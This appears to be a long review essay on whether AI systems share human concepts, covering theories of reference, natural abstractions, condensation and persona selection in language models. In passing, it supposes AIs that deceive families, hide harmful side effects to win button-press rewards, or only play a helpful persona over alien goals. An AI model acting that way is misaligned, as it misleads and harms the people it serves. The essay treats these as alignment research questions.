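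An intermediate theory might do better. In *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, Hao develops one for science, because description theories can't explain how a term keeps its referent when theories change, and causal theories make reference too easy. Stich also once thought the truth lay between the two, but gave up the idea. Philosophers test theories of reference against people's intuitions, and Stich argues that people have no clear intuitions about a term when the theory it belongs to is badly wrong. He reports that when people take a theory they accept, imagine scientists rejecting its claims one at a time, and ask at each step whether its main term still refers to anything, most eventually have no clear opinion.

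People's intuitions also differ. Mallon, Machery and colleagues (2009), in *Against Arguments from Reference*, discuss an experiment with a story much like Luke's. American participants were more likely than Chinese participants in Hong Kong to give the answer that fits the causal theory. They conclude that philosophers should stop inferring what exists from theories of reference.

Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, agrees that the definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise, but argues that this doesn't normally make it unclear what the terms refer to. That may be true of most terms in working theories, but it is less reassuring about terms from failed theories, which are the ones at issue here.

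Deciding whether a word refers to anything wouldn't settle what to value. In *The Flight to Reference*, Bishop and Stich argue that philosophers who draw conclusions about what exists from claims about what a word refers to always leave a crucial step undefended. An AI would need another step to get from "there is no such thing" to "the person who valued it has lost nothing". In *What Is a Theory of Mental Representation?*, Stich distinguishes the claim that beliefs don't exist from the weaker claim that a mature science won't mention them. Similarly, an AI whose model has no variable for depression shouldn't infer from this alone that there is no depression to cure.

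### How much of ordinary value is exposed

Few people now organize their lives around ghosts, and fewer care about absolute simultaneity. One commenter on Wei Dai's essay remarks that learning that apples are made of atoms has never made them harder to eat. *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth* (Schurz, 2011) gives a more rigorous reason not to worry much about mistaken concepts. It argues that when a new theory works in an area where an old one did, then under natural conditions the parts of the old theory responsible for its success correspond to something in the new one. Its examples include mass and, more surprisingly, phlogiston. Everyday psychology works well enough for people to raise children and run hospitals, so most of its concepts probably correspond to something.

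Those who are alarmed reply that the correspondence holds only where the old theory worked, and that it doesn't make the two concepts the same. *Meaning spaces* quotes the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who insists that Newtonian and Einsteinian mass refer to different things even at low speeds, where they can be measured in the same way.

Wellbeing is probably the safest of the large human values, but the concept may split, as mass did. Feeling good, getting what you want and having real friends usually go together, but a hospital patient under permanent mild sedation could feel good without the other two. According to Wei Dai, people ordinarily model pain as a label attached to a person, and physics has no such label.

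In the LessWrong exchange *When is a fetus or baby capable of feeling pain*, a skeptic sees no crisis in this. The skeptic thinks that a fetus comes to matter gradually, and that farming animals is acceptable but torturing them for fun is not. The skeptic adds that few other people seem troubled. This fairly describes how most people live. But a sliding scale of moral importance has to be based on something, and people who picked different features of the brain or behavior would reach different conclusions about billions of animals.

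Free will is a harder case, because people may want something impossible. Nichols (2011), in *Experimental philosophy and the problem of free will*, reports that people in diverse cultures reject determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. When asked in general terms, they tend to say that determinism would remove moral responsibility, but when asked about a particular wrongdoer, they tend to say that it wouldn't.

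Suppose that determinism is true and the everyday idea of free will is wrong. Caruso (2015), in *Free Will Eliminativism*, describes a later argument by Nichols that people could still say either that free will doesn't exist or that it exists but isn't what they thought. People concluded that witches don't exist, but when they discovered that whales aren't fish, they kept the concept of a whale and corrected it. Nichols argues that people use different conventions of reference in different contexts, so the first claim about free will can be true in one context and the second in another.

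Caruso thinks we must reject free will under either convention. The first people to use a word for whales could point at one, but nobody can point at free will, so they most likely named the feeling of choosing freely. Caruso argues that this feeling presents our choices as undetermined, so if they are determined, the name was attached to an illusion. *A Partial Defense of Compatibilism* uses Lewis's theory of reference to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues that as long as people have conflicting intuitions about the word "free", the word refers to some property that a person could have.

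Much of what seems to depend on free will would survive if Caruso is right. People could still keep promises, protect themselves from violent criminals and prefer persuasion to force. The belief most at risk is that a wrongdoer deserves to suffer even when the suffering helps nobody. An AI that took this belief from human concepts would have to determine whether it is a value or a mistake, and philosophers who agree on all the facts still disagree about that.

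The concept of a self hardly ever fails in everyday life, since surgeons have never divided anyone as in Parfit's example. Wei Dai notes that a person can be selfish by treating the object labeled "self" in her world model differently from everything else. An agent whose model contained only particles would need a detailed description of itself to do the same. Copying a mind would make that description ambiguous, and software is easy to copy. In *Do not tile the lightcone with your confused ontology*, Kulveit (2025) worries that people are already passing on their own narrow idea of a self to AIs, which have no need to identify with a single running instance. For humans, concerns about the concept of a self are mostly about the future, whereas courts already punish people on the assumption that they have free will.

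## When two minds can be sure of sharing a variable

Translating Anna's values would be much easier if every capable AI ended up with her concepts. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth developed, many different kinds of mind come to use the same small, high-level summaries of the world, which leave out nearly all the physical detail but still support good predictions. A mouse running from a cat needs to track the cat's position and direction, but it can ignore the cat's individual hairs, because noise soon swamps any effect they have. A robot that had to avoid the cat could ignore them too.

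### The parts of the hypothesis

*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) separates several claims that people had been treating as one. The background claim, which hardly anyone disputes, is that the world can be summarized well. For example, an engineer can describe a computer chip by its electrons, its voltages or its logic, and each description is far smaller than the one before and predicts almost as well.

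The universality hypothesis is the claim that most minds learn similar abstractions. Chan, Lang and Jenner divide it into four parts, which a rotating gear helps to illustrate:

- Minds draw on one fairly small pool of information. Some track the gear's speed and others its temperature, but none tracks the jiggling of one particular atom.
- The pool consists of roughly distinct items. Minds track speed or temperature, rather than arbitrary mixtures of the two.
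- A general-purpose mind can learn any item when it needs to, as someone who has never seen snow learns the concept from a few examples.
- Both humans and machine-learning models are minds of this kind.

The redundant information hypothesis is that these abstractions can be described mathematically as functions of information that is present in many places. Any patch of the gear is enough to work out its speed, but a distant patch is not enough to work out the velocity of a single atom. Chan, Lang and Jenner also claim that most information is like the atom's velocity, because influences travel step by step and lose detail to noise at each step.

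In the best case, human values would be natural abstractions, and an AI would already have a variable for each of them. Even if they weren't, an AI with simple representations of many other human concepts would be easier to inspect. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, a profile of the research programme, describes the more ambitious goal of finding the part of an AI that works like a utility function and replacing it with the user's values, expressed in abstractions the AI already has.

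The way babies learn words offers some support. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. So few examples can't single out one meaning from all the things a word could mean, so a baby must have narrowed down the candidates before hearing the word. This is good evidence about humans but much weaker evidence about minds in general, because humans share a brain design.

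### The theorem

Wentworth and Lorell prove a narrower result than the hypothesis. It gives conditions under which one mind can be certain that its latent variable is a function of another mind's latent variables, whatever those are. This is the direction that matters for Anna, because such a function could translate from the AI's model to hers.

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models include two observables, X₁ and X₂, which we can picture as far apart in space or time. Alice explains them with a latent variable Λ_A and Bob with Λ_B. The theorem makes two assumptions about both of them. They agree on observables, which means that they give every combination of X₁ and X₂ the same probability. And each one's latent mediates between the observables, which means that it accounts for everything the two have in common:

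P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

Suppose X₁ is a morning's rolls of a loaded die and X₂ is an afternoon's. Many sixes in the morning are a reason to expect many in the afternoon. But once you know how the die is loaded, the morning's rolls don't help you predict the afternoon's, so the loading is a mediator.

A latent is redundant if you can work it out from either observable alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

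For example, almost any small patch of a photograph of a bicycle shows the bicycle's color. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable "natural" if it is both a mediator and redundant.

Their central result is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Once you know the mediator's value, X₁ and X₂ are independent of each other. But you can calculate the redundant variable from either one, and the two answers always match. Independent results can match every time only if there is just one possible result. For example, two people tossing coins in separate rooms will always get the same result only if both coins have heads on both sides, or both have tails on both sides. So the mediator's value determines the redundant variable's value.

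If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's latent, which we assume is a mediator, determines it. Alice can be sure of this without knowing anything else about how Bob thinks.

Naturality is also necessary, because Bob may use any mediator. He could use X₁ itself, since once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. If Alice's latent is a function of whatever mediator Bob might use, it must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well, and it therefore meets the definition of redundancy.

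This half of the proof also shows that the guarantee requires little of Bob. If X₁ is a video, he satisfies the theorem by storing it. Alice's variable is then a function of his only in the sense that the tree in a video is a function of the pixels, and all the computation needed to recognize the tree is in that function. Sutter and colleagues found the same weakness in flexible maps, which can extract a concept from a network that never used it. The conclusion is much stronger if Bob's latent is natural too, because each latent then determines the other and they differ only in how the two minds label the values.

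Real cases are approximate, so the theorem comes with error terms, measured in bits of entropy. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss that nobody has seen. The redundancy error is the uncertainty that remains about the latent for someone who sees only one of the observables, and the mediation error measures how much the observables still have in common once the latent is known. With two observables, the uncertainty about the redundant variable for someone who knows the mediator is at most

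mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

### A gas and a coin

Temperature is the standard intuitive case. Suppose a container of gas has settled down and is divided into chunks that are small but still contain a great many molecules. Measuring any one chunk gives almost exactly the same temperature, so temperature is redundant. It is also a mediator, because the molecules' detailed motions are chaotic. Once you know the temperature, you can learn practically nothing from the details of one chunk about a chunk some distance away. Any mind that predicts the gas correctly and fully explains what distant chunks have in common must have a variable that determines the temperature.

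Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example uses a coin with an unknown bias, equally likely to be anywhere from always tails to always heads. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The more common side in the first batch is nearly redundant, because it is usually the more common side in the second batch too.

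It fails to be redundant only when the coin is almost fair. A batch of 1,000 flips pins down the bias to within about 0.03, so the result is in real doubt only for biases within 0.03 of one half. These make up about 6 percent of the possibilities, and in each of them the uncertainty is about one bit, so the average should be around 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058. The mediation error is zero, so by the theorem the coin's bias determines the winning side to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. (Counting the errors for the two batches separately brings this down to 0.058.)

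The winning side isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate. Even if we know that heads won both batches, the share of heads in one still helps us predict the share in the other. The bias comes closer, but no finite number of flips reveals it exactly. A looser definition, the stochastic natural latent, handles such cases. It requires only that someone who has seen one observable learns almost nothing more about the latent from the other.

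The theorem gives a much cleaner guarantee for the strict kind, so Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a strict one exists too. They announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* in 2025, but Harwood and Gillen found a fatal flaw in one step, which they described in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof, written with AI systems and checked by computer. It shows that the strict latent's total error is at most 1,771 times the stochastic one's. Others have since cut the factor to 96, and Lorell expects the true value to be around 2. The difference matters a great deal in practice, because at 96 an error of 0.01 bits could grow to 0.96 bits, nearly as much information as a coin toss.

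### What the theorem leaves open

A natural latent may not exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity calculated from X₁ always equals a quantity calculated from X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are otherwise independent. Many related things don't meet these conditions. For example, tall people tend to have tall siblings, but nothing you could measure precisely in either sibling accounts for the connection.

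The two minds must also make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, though they can disagree about everything else. This requirement is still awkward for Anna, who wants an AI's help because it predicts better than she does. In the example of the distant region, an AI planning to suppress the news knows that harm would probably go unreported, while Anna expects a report. The error terms don't cover this kind of disagreement.

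The two minds also have to divide the world into the same observables. Chan, Lang and Jenner describe two particles that are always on the same side of a line. If you list their positions, each position shows which side both are on, so the information is redundant. Physicists often describe such a pair by its center of mass and the distance between the particles instead. That removes the redundancy, because only the center of mass shows which side they are on. Both descriptions are correct, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either.

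Finally, the theorem guarantees that a function exists without providing it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two minds would still have to work out which words stand for which latents over which parts of the world. The function might also be too hard to compute. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a cryptographic scrambling function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even though the scrambled message fully determines the original. Similarly, an AI's variables could determine whether Anna's friend is happy, yet it could be practically impossible to work out the answer from them.

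### A stranger's private suffering

Suppose Anna wants a stranger not to be in pain. Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss a case like this, so what follows is an inference from their theorem, with invented numbers.

The man is as likely to be in pain as not. X₁ is his neighbor's impression of whether he is in pain, and X₂ is his doctor's. Each is right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Anna's latent, whether he is in pain, mediates perfectly between the two impressions. But someone who knows only one of the impressions still has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether he is in pain. The theorem's bound is then 1.44 bits, which is uninformative because there was only one bit of uncertainty to begin with.

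No proof could establish the guarantee here, because an AI could drop the pain from its model and use the neighbor's impression as its latent. It would predict, just as Anna does, that the two impressions match 68 percent of the time, and its latent would be a valid mediator. But nothing in its model would determine whether the man was in pain. If it used that model to try to help him, it could at best improve the neighbor's impression.

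More evidence would change this. If 25 people on each side had independent impressions, each right 80 percent of the time, the redundancy error would fall below 0.005 bits and the bound below 0.01. So the theorem could cover the pain of someone whose family, colleagues and doctors all see different signs of it, even though none of them can feel it.

However, their impressions would have to be independent once we know whether he is in pain. A man who puts on a brave face does it for everyone, which gives all the impressions a second common cause. Each group could then recover how he presents himself, rather than whether he is in pain. His nervous system may well record the pain in several places, but Anna makes no predictions about his neurons, so an AI would have nothing there to agree with her about. The guarantee is therefore weakest for people who suffer alone or hide their pain, and they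 are some of the people Anna would most want an AI to notice.

### Criticisms of the research programme

In 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner objected mainly that the theorems of the time didn't support the hypothesis. None of them showed that training or evolution leads different minds to the same abstractions, or that abstractions are distinct items, since the mathematics lumped all the redundant information together. They also didn't show that the summaries are small, although Wentworth had described a claim about small summaries as "basically proven". Wentworth largely agreed, and admitted he had been overexcited about that last point after relying on intuitions from physics.

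The 2025 theorem leaves most of this gap open, because it shows what follows if a mind has certain latents but doesn't show which latents a mind will learn. Wentworth and Lorell give sensible reasons to expect convergence, though these are not yet theorems about learning. A natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, so a mind with limited capacity would tend to use it. It is also the largest redundant variable, so it suits a mind that must avoid depending on any single input.

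Chan, Lang and Jenner were also worried that nobody had run major experiments, though testing the hypothesis was the original reason for developing the theory. The programme has always been small. Shallow Review estimates its size at the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed Wentworth's work in the same month. He explains its appeal with the example of predicting one gas particle's velocity after a long time. You can either simulate every particle perfectly or make a statistical estimate based on the energy. Short of a perfect simulation, no other quantity would let a superintelligence predict even slightly better than a physicist. The hope is that trees and windows are like energy in that no better variable could replace them.

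Soares thought the mathematics fell well short of that. One theorem held only for infinitely many variables, but there are only finitely many windows. Another assumed that a small summary exists, which was what needed explaining. Wentworth conceded that this was a large gap. The 2025 theorem answers the objection about infinity, since it works for two observables and has explicit error bounds, but it still assumes that a natural latent exists. Soares guesses that any definition loose enough to include windows will include a huge number of abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals will determine which of them it uses.

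*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that when two minds share abstractions, it is mostly because the minds are alike. For example, a system with a black-and-white camera won't learn "blue". Goals matter as well. Suppose two agents can move around a board of 36 pixels, flipping pixels between black and white, and both must use short programs. One scores points for a black top half and a white bottom half, and the other for a white rim around a black center. The first agent will learn the concept "top half" and the second "rim", even though they have the same board and senses.

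Wentworth replied that the hypothesis requires a shared environment but not shared senses or goals. Minds with very different senses need to be more capable before they converge. People, for example, can't see infrared or radio waves but developed concepts of both. Goals can also differ, provided they call for general competence, and Wentworth accepts that a failure to converge in that case would count against the hypothesis. A mind can avoid natural abstractions if it computes everything in enormous detail or gets things wrong, but it has to use them to reason correctly with little computation.

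This clarification is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. If an AI lacks a human concept, a defender can say that the AI isn't capable enough yet or hasn't needed the concept. Another commenter's point seems better for Anna's purposes. If both agents are on the same board, each has to predict the other, so each has a reason to learn the other's concepts. An AI that works among people is in the same position.

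The examples are another weakness. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for repeatedly using gases, dogs, trees and biased coins, and very rarely mentioning friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness, although human values are why many people care about the theory. The post proposes a standard set of concepts for testing the mathematics, ranging from an orange and a particular ball named Bluey to monogamy and consciousness.

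The discussion below the post suggests how hard the upper end will be. One commenter gives the example of honesty. Someone who sets a poisoned trap for ants deceives them, but we wouldn't normally call him dishonest, because he isn't communicating with them. A superintelligence might regard people the same way. Another commenter thinks that "honest" implies approval, which is why a wartime ambush seems at most borderline dishonest. If so, an AI could predict everything about the ambush and still not know whether the word applied. Even chairs are a doubtful case, because stools and airplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them, which depends on human bodies as much as on the furniture.

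### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat has developed a rival formal theory called condensation. Demski (2025) explains it in *Condensation* with the example of an information desk. Each visitor brings one or more questions, which a clerk answers from a set of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with a relevant tag. The aim is to organize the notebooks so that the clerk carries as little text as possible.

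Suppose some visitors ask about fluids and others about animal populations, and that both subjects use differential equations. The equations take up 20 pages, the rest of fluids 40, and the rest of populations 30. This is how many pages the clerk has to fetch:

| | Fluids only | Populations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One big notebook | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Two notebooks, with the equations copied into each | 60 | 50 | 110 |
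| Three notebooks, with the equations in their own | 60 | 50 | 90 |

The third arrangement is at least as good as the others whatever the visitor asks, and it is the only one that treats differential equations as a separate concept. Ordinary data compression does not separate concepts this way. It minimizes the total length and typically produces an unreadable block that the clerk would have to unpack in full to answer any question.

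In the theory, the notebooks are latent variables, and the questions are the variables someone wants to predict or explain. Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, uses a text of three words. A concept can be about any one word, any two or all three, which makes seven possible scopes. The concepts that apply to a word must together be enough to reconstruct it. "The topic is animals" is not enough alone, because the word could be "cat" or "dog".

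Information theory sets a minimum length for the text needed to answer any set of questions. A condensation is perfect if it meets that minimum for every set. Eisenstat proved that two nearly perfect condensations of the same variables must roughly correspond. In the perfect case, each concept matches when taken together with all the broader concepts above it, such as fluid mechanics plus the differential equations it relies on.

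Wentworth and Lorell's result that two natural latents determine each other is a special case of this. The extra generality is useful because a natural latent is a single unit, whereas a condensation divides shared information into separate concepts. This partly answers Chan, Lang and Jenner's objection about distinctness. According to Demski, Eisenstat finds Wentworth's approach too objective and is more interested in what agents can have in common than in a uniquely correct way to describe the world. But Demski points out that the mathematics so far does pick out a correct set of latents whenever its conditions hold.

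Those conditions are demanding because, in a perfect condensation, any single variable that a concept bears on must be enough to reveal it. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) relaxes this by requiring only that a large enough group of those variables reveal the concept. In one example, each observation is the total of two rolls, each with a different die from a bag of loaded dice. One total gives little information about either die, but a large collection of totals reveals how every die is loaded. A lonely man's pain would also fail the relaxed condition, since it affects too few of the things anyone observes.

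Concepts at similar scales are also a problem. Eisenstat imagines describing a view with one latent for a tree's overall shape and others for its branches. If a branch is large, you can't know the tree's shape without looking at it, so the two latents don't separate cleanly. Here he expects a looser match, with each variable in one mind determined by a few variables in the other. That would probably be enough for an AI to translate "depression" into the linked symptoms in its own model.

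Demski also notes that a nearly perfect condensation isn't always possible, and that the rule that the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag is hard to justify except by the theorems it makes possible. He adds that the score counts only the text the clerk fetches, not the work of deriving answers from it. Two minds could therefore have matching concepts by this standard even if translating between them took too long to compute.

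## Why training on human language might give an AI human concepts, and why it might not

Developers train language models to predict text, most of it written by people. This is a more direct reason to expect these models to learn human concepts than the theorems about shared latents.

### The argument from prediction

1. What people write depends on latent variables in their own world models. Anna's letters depend on what she believes about her friend, what she hopes for and how she feels that day.
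2. Anyone who knew the values of those variables could predict her next sentence better than someone who knew only which words tend to follow which.
3. Training rewards good predictions, so it favors a model that infers the variables from the text so far.
4. Given enough text and capacity, the model comes to contain variables that do the same work as the human ones.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, illustrate this with a story that a Claude model completed. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. He gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue a story like this plausibly, a model has to track what each character knows and wants.

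An example with invented numbers shows how much the model can gain at step 3. Suppose half the letters come from happy writers and half from unhappy ones. Happy writers end on a cheerful line 90 percent of the time, and unhappy writers 20 percent. A model that ignores mood can do no better than give a cheerful ending a probability of 0.55, which leaves 0.99 bits of uncertainty about the ending. A model that has inferred the mood from the rest of the letter has 0.60 bits left on average. Training would therefore reward the model for tracking mood even if no letter mentioned it.

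Step 4 is the least secure, because different variables can sometimes predict the same text equally well. The argument also applies better to people's beliefs than to the things those beliefs are about. Anna's letters depend on whether she thinks her friend is happy. His actual happiness affects them only if she gets news of him, so a model needs only her estimate to predict them. Training on human text also gives a model people's mistaken concepts along with their sound ones. To predict the villager of 1700, for example, it needs a variable for bad air.

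### Whether an English sentence is enough

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argues in the discussion under *The Pointers Problem* that if an AI has human concepts, people might be able to pick them out just by talking to it. He expects an advanced AI to understand very well what people mean by English words, and even what they would want the words to refer to if they were more intelligent and their concepts more coherent. A person could then describe a variable in her own world model to find the matching one in the AI's.

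Wentworth replies that the AI also has to do what people mean. Suppose developers train an AI to maximize how often a man pushes a button, and he promises to push it if the AI designs a fusion power generator for him. The AI may know exactly what he has in mind, but it will still give him a design with harmful side effects if he is unlikely to notice them before he pushes the button.

Ngo answers that this is a different problem. Wentworth had asked which variables correspond to the ones in a person's model, and Ngo thinks the English sentence identifies them. Ngo calls getting an AI to care about them the motivation problem. He imagines talking to an alien until they agree on what human happiness is. If the alien still doesn't care about it, that seems quite different from the problem of a child who believes in ghosts.

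Wentworth responds that a matching variable may exist somewhere in the AI, but people can't reward the AI for the right thing until they know which variable it is or can single it out some other way. He therefore describes the pointers problem as specifying what we mean well enough that an AI that followed the specification would do it. For example, an alien that obeyed every command would still need commands that covered everything the speaker cared about that the alien wouldn't guess, and one that learned from rewards would need examples that rewarded only the right thing.

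Ngo seems right that caring is a separate problem, and this description mostly leaves it out. People still dispute whether a sentence is a good enough specification, though for everyday requests it usually is. One later commenter points out that people can ask a robot run by a language model to pass the butter, and it passes the butter on the table.

Another commenter doubts that the sentence picks out the right variable. An AI's concept of a fusion power generator might include little beyond what makes fusion efficient, while the person's concept includes safety guidelines. Both would use the same words, much as physicists kept the word "gravity" when their theory of it changed. This is less worrying for a model trained on human text, since people who write about reactors often write about safety. But the model might learn only that people expect generators to be safe, and still plan with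 a concept that leaves safety out.

### Knowing how people use a concept

An AI that is good with human words might have any of three things, which the hospital's AI can illustrate.

| What the AI has | What it can do | A person who has it |
|---|---|---|
| A model of how people use the concept | Predict when people will call a patient well | A historian who can predict whom a judge in 1650 would have called a witch |
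| A concept of its own with the same extension, meaning that it applies to the same cases | Judge which patients are well | A swindler who knows exactly what makes his victims miserable |
| A goal stated in that concept | Act to make patients well | A good nurse |

The argument from prediction most easily supports the claim that an AI will learn how people use words, because text records that usage. But people misapply words when they are wrong about the facts. Suppose a patient's family don't know that he is sedated, and they write to relatives that he is doing well. A model that predicts their letters should predict that they will say this, even though a concept of wellbeing that applies to the right cases should not apply to him.

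An AI with the goal of making people say that patients are well could achieve it by deceiving the families, so giving it that goal would repeat the mistake of maximizing Anna's estimate.

An AI trained on human language might learn more than how people use words. A commenter on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) compares human values to a mathematics problem, where knowing the right answer helps you predict students' mistakes. Similarly, people often try and fail to explain what they would value if they thought harder, and a predictor would do better if it had worked out what they were trying to express. This argument is persuasive where people later correct themselves in writing, because the model then has to predict the corrections too. It is weaker for mistakes that nobody discovers.

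Ordinary tests can't easily show whether a model has human concepts. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that an exam designed for people is a valid test of a language model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways people do. Otherwise, the model may answer correctly while using a concept that no human has.

### Concepts that depend on the thinker

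In a 2024 post, Wentworth guesses that most of the disagreement with Yudkowsky about AI comes from Yudkowsky rejecting the natural abstraction hypothesis and expecting AIs to think in fundamentally alien terms, at least where it matters. Wentworth says that if this view were right, a 99 percent chance of doom would be reasonable. An AI could hardly follow instructions if they had no faithful translation into its own concepts, or only one so long that training would need extreme precision to instill it. If most human concepts do translate, training an AI to follow instructions becomes possible again. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's view a probability of perhaps 10 to 20 percent.

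Yudkowsky replies that he expects noticeable overlap between human and AI concepts that only help to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects less overlap in concepts about what an agent can do with things. He expects the largest differences in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the thinker's own internals.

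Yudkowsky's example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". Easiness is not a property of the environment, and an AI may have nothing like effort. Instead of having a single concept of easiness, it might sort problems by how well each of seven different methods works on them. Yudkowsky allows that "easy to understand" may be general enough for an AI to have a matching concept. He considers human values heavily reflective, along with corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it. He says people rarely notice that a concept is reflective, because they see its boundary as part of the world.

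In the discussion that followed, "appealing" was another example of a reflective concept, while "apple" and "gluon" were examples of concepts that are not reflective. Marriage was disputed. After a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say that two people were never married, while their friends say that they were. But much of what people value does seem reflective, including their feelings and their control over their own futures, whereas a robot that only wanted less blue in the world would need to think about itself only if it were blue.

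One commenter replies that what is internal to people is external to an AI. Human values affect behavior, so an AI that had to predict people efficiently would probably represent their values explicitly. This seems right. A sighted teacher can learn which diagrams are useless to a blind student, and an AI that never makes an effort could learn which explanations are hard for Anna. But the concept it learned would be "easy for Anna", and if its goal used its own idea of "easy" instead, it could write explanations she couldn't follow. The commenter also sees little reason to expect that an AI's own values would, by default, have much to do with its representation of ours.

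Human text probably matters most for reflective concepts. A mind could discover electrons by experiment without reading any text, but it would have much less reason to form the concept "easy for a human to understand". A language model has to learn something like that concept because people often write about what confuses them. Training on language therefore helps with the very concepts that Yudkowsky thinks an AI is least likely to form from its environment.

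Yudkowsky also doubts that machine learning could reliably direct an AI at an intended goal even if the AI had the right concept, and guesses that this is their larger disagreement. Wentworth responds that they mostly agree about this, and hopes for methods that would instead redirect an AI by changing its internals.

### Choosing a character whose goals are already human

Training on text may also affect which concepts an AI's goal uses. According to Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, learning to predict text teaches a model to simulate many characters. They say that later training, called post-training, mainly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to.

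This would help with the pointers problem, because characters in human writing already have goals in human terms. A kind nurse in a novel wants her patients to recover, rather than just to give higher scores on a questionnaire. If post-training selected a character like her, the AI would get the concept of recovery along with the goal, and nobody would have to locate the right variable first.

Marks and colleagues give two main reasons to expect something like this. First, post-training may mostly draw out abilities a model already has rather than teach it fundamentally new ones. Second, playing a character is a simple way to do what post-training rewards, since post-training consists almost entirely of conversations that a helpful and knowledgeable person could have had. Training probably favors adapting an existing mechanism over building a new one, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb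 bones for different uses in different animals. They report that the concepts researchers can identify inside a model mostly keep their meaning through post-training, but warn that concepts left over from human text may be the easiest to recognize. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A case for model persona research* is also hopeful, and describes studying such characters as an especially tractable way to steer what models do in unfamiliar situations.

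An AI might play the nurse without being like her. *How persona training could fail* describes a hypothetical actor hired to follow a grieving man and copy everything he does. For a week, nobody can tell them apart. Then a doctor offers each of them a cure for the man's parent for a hundred thousand dollars. The man pays at once, although it is all he has, and the actor refuses, because he only took the job for the money. The difference shows only when acting like the man requires a sacrifice, so a developer who had only watched the AI do ordinary work might not know whether it was like the nurse or only playing her.

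Marks and colleagues take this possibility seriously. They describe a range of views. At one end, the underlying model has alien goals and merely plays the Assistant. At the other, it is a neutral simulator and only the characters have goals. They don't claim to know which view is correct. If the first is, the Assistant's human concepts would tell us little about the concepts that define the AI's real goal.

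### What reinforcement learning might change

The argument from prediction applies only while training rewards a model for matching what people write. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model earns a reward when an automatic check finds that its program runs correctly or its answer to a mathematics problem is right. The reward doesn't depend on whether a person would have reached the result the same way.

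In *Foom & Doom 2*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that when a language model's output forms part of a skillful plan, the explanation is almost entirely that humans would output the same thing. Other kinds of AI don't need human examples. Marks and colleagues mention networks that started from random numbers and became better than any human at chess and Go. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes warns against assuming that future agents built mainly on reinforcement learning will resemble language models just because people call both AI. But in *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, Byrnes (2026) objects both to the pessimists Yudkowsky and Soares and to the people who work on language models.

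The most detailed pessimistic argument is in Bostock's *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026). Bostock accepts, for the sake of argument, that post-training selects a character, and compares a language model to a betting market. Predicting human text makes the bettors who are good at anticipating people rich. "Helpful" is then easy to teach, because a few examples of helpful behavior only have to move money between bettors who are already rich. But no superintelligence wrote any of the text, so no rich bettor knows how a superintelligence would behave.

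Bostock expects reinforcement learning to strengthen different parts of the model from those that learned to imitate people. Suppose a model's reasoning is usually about as good as that of a person with an IQ of 160, but varies from 120 to 200. The parts that imitate people are most active in the reasoning at the 120 level, because many people write like that and practically nobody writes at the 200 level. Training rewards the better reasoning, so it weakens these parts relative to newer ones. The model would eventually have to make choices about things that humans have no concepts for. Bostock illustrates this with nonsense words, asking what a virtuous character would think about "plorking humanity's greenge". People's values would also change if they became far more intelligent, but people learn differently from AIs, so Bostock expects an AI that started with our concepts to extend them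 differently.

The best reply is a comment by Fiora on *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*. Fiora agrees that reinforcement learning builds new circuits, but expects most of them to hold skills for particular kinds of problem. Such circuits have no goals of their own, and developers still train the model to use its skills for whatever the user asks. Training would also strengthen some human traits, such as diligence, and weaken the ones that lead to mistakes. Motives instilled earlier would mostly persist, with no sudden break when the model became superintelligent. Fiora's main worry is that rewarding relentless focus might make a model more like the relentless, malicious AIs in the fiction it was trained on. Developers could counter this by alternating reinforcement learning with further training of the model's character, and by keeping its reasoning in readable English.

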